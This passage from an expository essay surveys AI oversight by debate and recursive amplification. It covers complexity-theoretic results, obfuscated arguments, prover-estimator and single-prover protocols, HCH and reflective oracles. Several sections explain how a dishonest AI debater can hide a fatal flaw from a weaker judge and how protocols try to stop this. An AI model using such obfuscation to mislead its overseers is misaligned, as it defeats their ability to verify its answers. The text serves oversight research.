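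But the method requires a formula that the judge can turn into a polynomial. There is no such formula for whether a flaw in a holiday plan matters to the traveller. A debate still works in this case, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one question for the judge to answer.

### Cross-examination

The halving method fails if the debaters can't state their intermediate claims precisely. Those claims were single numbers in the prime debate, but in a debate about a computation that uses an enormous memory, they are complete memory states, which may be too long for the judge to read in the time available. In that case, Alice has to describe the middle state vaguely, and she can give her description one meaning when Bob attacks the first half of the computation and a different meaning when he attacks the second half.

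In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe running into the same problem in 2019 with human debaters who argued about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step was challenged by the honest debater, who had too little space to explain the trick.

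Their remedy is cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate and show the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it cannot choose the meaning that is now most convenient. If Alice's copies always give the same meaning, Bob attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If they give different meanings, he shows the judge the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy, but for human debaters Barnes and colleagues had to devise substitutes for copying, such as teams of two in which one member leaves the room.

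In the complexity model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims to have a proof of exponential length that the answer is "yes". The judge could never read it, but each rule for checking it involves only a few of its bits. Bob asks separate copies of Alice for individual bits. If the copies answer consistently, their answers define a single supposed proof. If the correct answer is "no", this supposed proof breaks a rule. Bob finds the broken rule and quotes the few bits it involves, and the judge checks them.

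László Babai, Fortnow and Lund had proved a similar result for a judge who questions two provers that cannot communicate. Since NEXP is provably larger than NP, a polynomial-time judge who cross-examines the provers can settle some questions that the same judge could not settle by checking a written proof of polynomial length. The corresponding statement for ordinary debate is still a conjecture.

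All this assumes that Bob knows where the flaw is. Barnes and colleagues already worried about arguments so large that neither debater could find the flaw. This problem becomes central when debaters have limited computing power.

### How little the judge has to read

In the 2018 model, the judge reads the whole transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of it the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the input and the transcript to answer correctly whenever the honest debater plays optimally.

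The first method is the evaluation game played on a circuit, which is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The debaters start at the output gate and work back towards the input. At an "and" gate, the debater who claims its value is 0 points to an input they say is 0. At an "or" gate, the debater who claims its value is 1 points to an input they say is 1. When they reach a bit of the original input, the judge looks it up. This takes one bit for each level of the circuit, plus one for the final look-up.

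The second method is better for deep circuits. Alice, who argues that the output is 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her values or writes down the address of one gate that is wrong. As a small example, take three gates:

- Gate 1 is "input 1 and input 2".
- Gate 2 is "input 3 or input 4".
- Gate 3, the output, is "gate 1 and gate 2".

For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, all three gates have the value 1, so Alice's claim is false. She writes 0, 1, 0 for the gates. Her output follows from her values for the first two gates, so the mistake must be in an earlier gate, and Bob points to gate 1. The judge reads Alice's value for this gate, 0, and its two inputs, both 1. Since "1 and 1" is 1, Alice loses. If she had written the correct values, Bob would have pointed to the output gate, where her 1 would have contradicted her claim. Whenever the inputs are right and the output is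 wrong, at least one of the written gate values doesn't follow from that gate's two inputs.

A circuit with s gates needs addresses of $\log_2 s$ bits, and the judge reads three more bits to check the gate, for a total of at most $\log_2 s + 3$. For a circuit with $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, that is 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply this trick to the judge. By the 2018 theorem, every question in PSPACE has a debate whose judge runs in polynomial time. This judge can be written as a circuit whose size is polynomial in the input length $n$. Alice writes out the values of all the circuit's gates, and Bob points to a faulty one. The judge then doesn't have to run the circuit, and reads only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

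Nor can so few bits settle anything much harder. If a judge reads at most $a \log_2 n$ bits, and each answer determines where to look next, there are only about $n^a$ places where the judge could ever look. One can therefore write down the judge's whole procedure as a table of polynomial size, and shorten the debate to polynomial length. The result is an exact match:

$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly} = \{\, f : \text{a judge can settle } f \text{ by reading } O(\log n) \text{ bits} \,\}$$

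The "/poly" means that the machine also gets a helper text of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Here the helper text is the judge's table.

If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge has to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, because otherwise the judge would never look at some input bit in any debate. Letting the judge choose bits at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits. For many questions, proving even a slightly higher minimum would be a breakthrough. Proving that the judge must read $\log_2 n + 6$ bits for some problem in NP would show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates, whereas the best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

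For an input of a million bits, the minimum is roughly 20 bits. The upper bound also depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has $n^3$ gates, where $n$ is the input length, the method takes about 63 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in general when they write that such an input needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem. Still, 63 bits is very few, and the judge only needs to look up four places and apply the rule for one gate.

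The count leaves out what the judge must already know. To check gate number 700,000, the judge must know the gate's type and its two inputs, so somebody has to supply a trustworthy plan of the circuit. The count also leaves out the debaters' work. Alice must write out a million values, and Bob must recompute them until he finds a mistake. If Bob accepts them all, the judge approves the computation after reading almost none of it, on the assumption that Bob would have found any mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and leave open whether a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the debaters are limited.

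## Debate with limited debaters

The theorems about ideal debaters assume that an honest debater finds every flaw in a false argument. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters in their physics experiments could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

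### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Bob can refute this without finding a factor. By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, if N is an odd prime, then $2^{N-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. But $2^{90}$ leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, so 91 is not prime. Alice argues:

1. No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
2. No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.
3. A composite number below 100 always has a divisor from 2 to 9, so 91 is prime.

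Bob knows that step 1 or step 2 is false. He tries the numbers, finds that 7 divides 91, and wins.

The same debate can be held about RSA-2048 instead of 91. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly establish that it is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a feasible time. If Alice splits the range of possible divisors in half again and again, she makes about $10^{308}$ claims about single numbers, and exactly one of them is false. Bob can't reliably tell which half contains the false claim, because if he could, he could factor the number. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she can still make the argument.

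A richer language would not help this judge. Every claim in the debate is elementary arithmetic, which the judge already understands. Even a judge who could define arithmetical truth in set theory would not know which claims to check.

The judge also cannot simply side with Bob when he says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar can say the same about an honest argument. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the honest debater supports the answer with a proof that the primality test works, and the dishonest one replies that some step of this proof must be wrong. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one, so the judge is unlikely to tell them apart by checking a few steps of each.

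Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater might explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor. They found no such difference in the physics debates. They also describe how to build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such subclaims are all false is about 1 in 1,000, so the debater almost certainly ends up defending something true, without knowing where the argument went wrong.

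Honest arguments in these debates were often long too. In one partly expanded example with about 30 claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side. A judge who is 99% confident in each of 100 independent steps should be only 37% confident that all of them are right.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP except that the judge can use randomness. For ideal debaters, the class was PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination.

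### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to make Alice write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly efficient because the judge must also do far less work than the debaters.

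The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. Suppose a computation takes T steps, some of which are questions to a person. The version with cross-examination works like the debate about circuits. Alice writes out every step, predicting the human answers, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, asking a person if necessary. By Theorem 5.3, the honest debater does work proportional to at most T log T, the judge's time grows only with log T and the length of a question, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

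An obfuscated argument can't succeed here, even though Alice has unlimited computing power, because Bob can go through the steps one by one until he reaches the first wrong one.

People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each judgement as a probability. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her prediction.

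This version (Theorem 6.2) requires that small changes in human judgement have a limited effect on the final answer. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times δ. The number of human judgements needed is proportional to K². If K doesn't depend on T, neither does this number, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. (A computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.) For fragile computations, K can be about as large as T, in which case the method doesn't reduce the number of human judgements.

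The larger problem is the transcript, which must consist of steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this transcript can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. The debaters then have to go back to exploring the argument by splitting claims into parts, which brings back the risk of obfuscation.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

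*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the splitting but gives Bob an easier task. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part is to be true. In outline, the protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
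4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

Suppose Bob gives the last claim probability p. If Alice said "too low", she gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false. If she said "too high", she loses 1 − p if the claim is true and gains p if it is false. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. In earlier rounds, Alice earns similar rewards for spotting that Bob's estimate for a claim doesn't fit his estimates for its parts. Later rounds have higher stakes, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses when Bob finally has to be accurate.

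Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice picks a part and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". Alice therefore gains nothing on average by hiding a flaw from Bob if she doesn't know where it is either.

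The soundness half of Theorem 6.1 generalises this. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average payoff low if she often answers wrongly. His probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from accurate ones.

The theorem measures Bob's work by the size of a circuit that may consult Alice's strategy at every gate. This size is proportional to

$$\frac{q\, 2^{2q}\, n\, d^2}{\eta^2}$$

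where n is the length of the question, d the number of rounds and η the permitted error. The factor $2^{2q}$ doesn't grow with n, so in theory Bob's work remains comparable to Alice's. But the theorem sets q at roughly $c\,(8/\varepsilon)^c$ when the full argument has length $n^c$, with ε below one half. For c = 2, that formula gives more than 512 subclaims if we ignore its unstated constant, and $2^{2q}$ is then above $10^{308}$. No real system could do that much work.

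The proof also gives no practical way to find Bob's strategy. It constructs the strategy by gradient descent, improving it step by step, but each step requires the true answers, which neither debater can feasibly compute. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough strategy.

### Stability and Barnes's objection

An honest Alice must also be able to win. The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 guarantees this if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if shifting the probability of every subclaim by less than ε shifts the probability of the main claim by less than ε/2.

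An argument with ten parts that all have to be true is not stable. Lowering the probability of each part from 1 to 0.99 lowers the probability of the main claim to about 0.90. That is a drop of almost ten percentage points, and the condition allows only half a point. Bob could therefore give an honest claim a probability that is much too low while staying close to the truth on every part, and Alice would receive little reward for exposing him. The same change would hardly affect a claim supported by a majority of 99 independent pieces of evidence.

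If stability fails, a dishonest Alice still gains nothing, but an honest one may be unable to win. The paper therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness rather than safety. The exception is when developers create stability by taking a majority vote over many pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the pieces being independent, because ten news reports that copied the same mistaken source would outvote a few accurate ones. The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent.

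The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. When Alice commits to her strategy first and Bob replies as well as he can, she answers more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of questions correctly at equilibrium, but the theorem does not identify which ones.

Beth Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of their own work. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into parts. A judge can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing so without also rejecting long, honest arguments that depend on every step, and the protocol's stability condition excludes such arguments. Barnes therefore held that the protocol does not solve the original examples.

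Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes to elaborate. Pfau thought most people who knew about the problem should significantly change their views on learning that obfuscation threatens only the usefulness of debate. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem.

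Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways Bob cannot defend against. So the guarantee requires Bob to be nearly as capable as Alice, though the judge can be much weaker than both.

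### How much checking is unavoidable

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced this protocol with a simpler one for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which parts are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a part at random for the next round.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and concludes that most of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would object that her argument is too sensitive to individual mistakes.

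The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is the smallest number for which Bob can choose probabilities that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of hitting an error in any set of errors that changes the conclusion. In the example, ρ is just under 4. Bob's chance of following an error through all d rounds is at least $1/\rho^d$. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so Bob needs about 4,700 repetitions to catch a lie with 99% probability. The full tree of claims would have 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, end points.

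This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Bob's strategy also doesn't depend on Alice's, and he doesn't need to know which of her claims are false.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least $(1-2\delta)\rho^d$ judgements, counting both Bob's questions and the judge's. For an argument whose parts must all be true, ρ equals the number of parts. If such an argument splits into ten parts at each of six levels, it has a million questions at the bottom, and 99% reliability takes at least 980,000 judgements.

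This theorem supports Barnes's objection. It holds whatever language or axioms the checker uses, because it depends only on how many answers the checker sees. A debater could do better only by understanding something about the questions themselves, as a mathematician often knows which step of a proof to distrust. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters have such understanding.

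### A single system and random checks

All these protocols rely on a second AI system that is about as capable as the first and has an incentive to oppose its lies. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue in *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026) that such an opponent may not be available. Their judge questions a single system.

The random questions that let a judge settle PSPACE problems with a single prover don't work here, because human judgement isn't given as a polynomial. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method works for all computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

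They therefore consider computations whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their most economical protocol for this case (Theorem 4.10) has four steps:

1. The system carries out the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a cryptographic hash function. It cannot feasibly change an entry later without changing the fingerprint.
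3. It gives the judge a short cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and the system reveals them. The judge asks the oracle the same questions and compares the answers.

For ε = 1%, the judge checks 200 answers, however long the list is. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, there is about a 13% chance that the judge checks none of the wrong ones. Three independent runs reduce that chance to about 0.25%.

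The fingerprint works only because the system's computing power is limited. A system with unlimited power could find a second list with the same fingerprint and choose its answers after seeing which entries the judge wants. Chen and colleagues also offer protocols that are safe against liars with unlimited computing power, but these take more communication and more of the judge's time. Limited computing power can therefore help the judge by stopping a liar from escaping a commitment, although it hurts the judge when it stops an honest debater from finding a flaw.

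*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that any debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees, so in principle a judge with a little more computing power could do the opponent's job.

Chen and colleagues have a second protocol (Theorem 5.4) that needs only one question to the oracle and no tolerance for errors. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, so the protocol may suit a database encoded in that form, but not a human judge.

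To make human judgements tolerant of errors, the paper suggests rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. That helps against random mistakes but not against a misconception that most people share. The judge must also know in advance which computation the system is supposed to carry out. The paper's open questions include how to verify work that the judge doesn't know how to specify and whether the protocols are practical.

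### A test with real language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), presented at an AAAI Summer Symposium, reports the only end-to-end test so far of prover-estimator debate with trained models. The test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about one billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and settled the final claims by majority vote.

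Training ran for up to 100 rounds. After each round, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts. Every fifth round, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much as it had before training. When Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion parameters, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

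A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 0.5, although it had access to the passage. The theory assumes a prover that can split a claim sensibly and an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot beat, and neither assumption held here. The judge's verdicts were also noisy, so the rewards were a poor guide to the truth.

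Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can optimise, rather than to model size. Their evidence is too weak to establish this. The prover received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, and the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. They also list small models and limited compute among the likely causes, and say the results do not refute the theory.

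The experiment also did not test obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and nobody planted hidden flaws or measured whether the estimator could cope with them. The experiment does show that setting up the rewards is not enough to produce the equilibrium in the theorem. But the prover, the estimator and the judge all worked with the same English passages and claims, so the judge's language was not the obstacle.

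## Recursive amplification

In debate, a second AI system argues against the first to help the judge. Iterated amplification instead gives the judge helpers, which are copies of the model the judge is training. The judge and helpers together outperform the model, the model learns to match them, and the judge then gets better helpers. Repeating this produces a hierarchy of overseers that resembles Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

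### Training a model on its own assistance

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, designed the method for tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or evaluate. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person who can't make that choice directly can ask which design would cost more, which would serve passengers better and what might go wrong with each, then weigh the answers.

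Call the model after n rounds of training model n. The next round goes like this:

1. The person receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of model n answers the subquestion. The person reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number, and then answers the original question.
3. The developers train the model to give that final answer directly, without the subquestions. The result is model n + 1.

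The overseer of model n + 1 is the person together with several copies of model n. Model 0 answers at random, so the first overseer is in effect the person alone. Model 1 learns the answers that a person can give unaided. The next overseer can then answer questions that split into ones model 1 can answer, and so on. Christiano and colleagues expect each overseer to be only "modestly smarter" than the current model. This is enough because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

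In practice the rounds overlap, because answering and training run in parallel. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers, so the person has to do this only some of the time.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model has to apply a permutation σ of 64 elements up to 64 times. To find σ¹³(x), the overseer asks for y = σ⁶(x), then for z = σ⁶(y), and finally looks up σ(z). A short program took the person's place and split every question this way. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

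These experiments show that the training can be stable without any outside measure of success. As the paper acknowledges, they provide no evidence that people can split up interesting real-world questions. Errors also accumulated. The model was always less accurate than the overseer it imitated, and the overseer was slightly less accurate on each harder level because it needed several correct answers from the level below.

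### HCH and Tarski's hierarchy

The ideal behind this training is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) by supposing that a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Together they form a tree, passing questions down and answers up. Christiano considered HCH the best precise description then available of a person's "enlightened judgment".

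Each overseer is one level above the model it trains, as each metalanguage is above its object language. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, describes an overseer, made up of the person and the copies, that produces the answers the model imitates and also inspects the model from time to time as it changes.

But every level uses the same language. In the permutation task, a model that can so far compute only σ⁶ can parse the question about σ¹³ as well as its overseer can. The overseer can answer it by calling the model twice, so the difference between the levels is computing power.

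Training also lets model n + 1 do by itself what its overseer did with help, without any change to its language. An object language can't catch up with its metalanguage in this way, because no formula of arithmetic, however long, defines arithmetical truth.

HCH doesn't reach even the first step of Tarski's hierarchy if the person behaves like a program and every chain of subquestions eventually ends. A program could then work through the whole tree, so an arithmetic formula defines the set of questions that HCH answers "yes".

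Amplification also differs from the supervisory tower that Gumbau Mezquita analysed, where every certificate depended on an uncertified supervisor at the top. Trust in amplification starts at the bottom, with a person who answers easy questions unaided, and each round of training has to preserve that trust.

### What an optimal model could answer

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) applies the method of the 2018 debate theorem to amplification. The person is a polynomial-time algorithm H that can consult the model M, and M may have unlimited computing power. A training method *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer that problem correctly. In amplification, a model is optimal if

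$$M(q) = H(q, M)$$

for every question q. The model must give the answer that H would give with the model's help.

Accessing a class means that H would be right to trust the answers if H knew that the model was optimal, even if H could not check them.

By this measure, a model that imitates an unaided person accesses only P. Amplification accesses EXP, and a version with pointers, explained below, accesses every decidable problem, meaning every problem that some program always answers correctly. These are lower bounds, so the methods might do better. Hubinger's post originally gave only PSPACE for amplification without pointers, but a commenter sketched a proof for EXP, and Hubinger, who was already preparing a similar one, accepted it.

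Unlike PSPACE, the class for ordinary debate, EXP is known to be larger than P. An optimal amplified model can therefore answer questions that its judge could not answer alone.

The proof for EXP works by asking about a long computation one step at a time. Suppose a Turing machine T settles some question p within $2^{100}$ steps. H cannot run T for that long, and the tape may become far too long to write down. But H can ask short questions of two kinds:

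- *(i)*: After step i, what state is T in, and what symbol is under its head?
- *(i, j)*: After step i, what symbol is j cells to the right of the head? (A negative j means to the left.)

H then follows these rules:

1. When asked whether T accepts p, H asks the model for the state after step $2^{100}$ and reports whether T has accepted. A machine that has stopped stays in its final state.
2. When asked about step 0, H reads the answer off p, since T hasn't done anything yet.
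3. When asked *(i)*, H asks the model for *(i − 1)*, *(i − 1, −1)* and *(i − 1, 1)*. That gives the previous state, the symbol under the head and the symbols on either side. H looks up T's rule for this state and symbol and works out the new state and the symbol now under the head.
4. When asked *(i, j)*, H asks for *(i − 1)* and looks up how far the head moved, which is h = −1, 0 or 1. The cell that is now at distance j was at distance j + h before. If j + h is 0, T has just written on that cell, and H knows what it wrote. Otherwise H asks for *(i − 1, j + h)*.

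For example, suppose that after step 41 T is in state A and reads a 1, with a 0 on the left and a 1 on the right. T's rule for this case is to write 0, move right and go into state B. So after step 42, T is in state B and reads a 1, with the 0 it just wrote on the left.

An optimal model gives the same answers as H. Its answers about step 0 are right, so its answers about step 1 are too, and so on up to step $2^{100}$.

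The step numbers are enormous but easy to write down. The number $2^{100}$ has 31 digits, so a question about the last step fits on one line. In general, a machine that takes exponentially many steps has step numbers of polynomial length, which H can read and copy. If T took $2^{2^{100}}$ steps, the number of the last step would have about $4 \times 10^{29}$ digits, and H could not ask about it.

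Pointers remove this limit. A pointer is a short reference to a text of any length, and the recipient can open just the part they need. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, also describes pointers to agents, which let a person send a follow-up question to a particular copy.

Hubinger stores the tape on each side of the head as a linked list, where each item contains one symbol and a pointer to the next item. H carries out one step of T and gives the model the new state, the new symbol and the two pointers. The model answers as H would from there, so its answer corresponds to the next step. H never writes down a step number or a whole tape, and the method works for any machine that eventually halts.

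The judge in these proofs, H, needs very little language. H looks up rules in a finite table, copies symbols and, in the version without pointers, subtracts 1 from a number. All the extra power comes from the model, which has to be right about every step of a computation that H could never follow to the end. If H consulted people instead of a model, the tree for the $2^{100}$-step computation would be $2^{100}$ levels deep.

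### Questions about the model's own answer

In Hubinger's proof for EXP, a question about one step leads only to questions about the step before. But the condition M(q) = H(q, M) applies to all questions, including ones that lead back to themselves. Let q be the question "Will the model answer 'no' to this question?" The person asks the model and wants to answer truthfully. If the model answers "no", the true answer is "yes", and vice versa. The person therefore gives the opposite of the model's answer, yet an optimal model has to give the same answer as the person.

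This argument also uses the liar paradox, but it rules out a kind of model, whereas Tarski's rules out a formula. It shows that no model can both give a definite answer to every question and always match its overseer. A richer language for the overseer wouldn't help, because the conflict is between these two requirements on the model.

The conflict disappears if the model may answer at random. If it answers "no" with probability p, the person contradicts it and answers "no" with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities are equal when p = 1/2. Graded verdicts on liar sentences had the same solution.

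*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) turned this trick into a general theorem. Its oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. The paper proves that there is an oracle that obeys these rules for every machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1.

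The counterpart of the liar sentence in this system is a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" more than half the time, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered "no". If the oracle answers "yes" less than half the time, the same reasoning shows that it should always have answered "yes". The oracle therefore has to answer "yes" with probability exactly 1/2, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

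*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts reflective oracles with the usual way of building oracles, which closely parallels Tarski's hierarchy. In the usual construction, type B machines can determine whether type A machines halt, type C machines can do this for types A and B, and no machine can do it for its own type. With a reflective oracle, there is only one level, and machines on it can query the oracle about each other.

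This matters if an overseer and a system each try to predict the other. Fallenstein and colleagues consider Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each pick heads or tails. The first wins if the picks match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player runs the other's program to predict its choice, both programs run forever. An oracle for ordinary programs doesn't help, because players that use it are no longer ordinary programs. With a shared reflective oracle, each player picks heads half the time, which is the game's standard solution. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses reflective oracles for players who would otherwise reason endlessly about each other's reasoning. Neither player has to be more powerful than the other, but both need an oracle more powerful than any ordinary program with a random number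 generator.

Questions with more than one consistent answer are more worrying than silly questions that a judge can harmlessly answer with a coin flip. Either "yes" or "no" would be a correct answer to "Will the model answer 'yes' to this question?", just as Kripke's sentence "this sentence is true" can consistently be true or false. A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, gave a more sinister example of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy in HCH gives this answer, the definition of HCH is satisfied. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined when questions can lead back to themselves, and would not count on any method to avoid the bad solutions by luck.

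### Limiting the depth

One remedy is to number the levels. Let HCH₀ be the person alone, and let HCHₙ₊₁ be the person with access to HCHₙ. No level can consult itself, so every question has a definite answer at each level. Suppose HCH₀ guesses "no" when asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If each higher level takes "you" to mean the level below, HCH₁ answers "yes", HCH₂ answers "no", and the answers alternate forever. Here amplification copies Tarski's solution, since each level makes claims only about the one below it. But the levels all use the same language and are distinguished only by their numbers.

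Another remedy sets no fixed limit on depth but requires every subquestion to be smaller than the question it came from, under some ordering that can't descend forever. The EXP proof does this with its step numbers. It is harder to say which of two questions in ordinary language is smaller. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that each person could also pass down a record of the questions asked so far. A copy who notices that A depends on B, B on C and C on A can then report that it couldn't make progress.

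Limiting the tree's depth reduces the range of problems it can settle. To evaluate a quantified Boolean formula like those in the debate theorem, a person can ask for its value with the first variable set to 0 and then to 1, and combine the two answers. This takes one level for each variable. So a tree whose depth grows polynomially with the length of the question can settle every problem in PSPACE but, like an ordinary debate, no others. If the total number of people must also be polynomial, the tree is a polynomial-time computation and can settle only problems in P.

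Christiano was asked what a small tree could do if it had ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted this, arguing that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

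### Can a real model be optimal?

Hubinger's results assume an optimal model, but one commenter argued that no real model can be optimal, because an optimal amplified model would solve problems outside P and physical machines can't. The existing arguments for the safety of amplification are about optimal models, so they don't establish that any real system is safe.

The first premise is reasonable if "in practice and for long inputs" is added. The qualification is needed because P concerns how running time grows with input length, and a laptop can solve small instances of very hard problems. Another commenter pointed out that people can solve many logic puzzles with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete (among the hardest in NP). The same commenter noted that people can't multiply a trillion numbers, a problem in P. The objection originally also assumed that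 PSPACE is larger than P, which is unproved, but the stronger result for EXP makes that assumption unnecessary.

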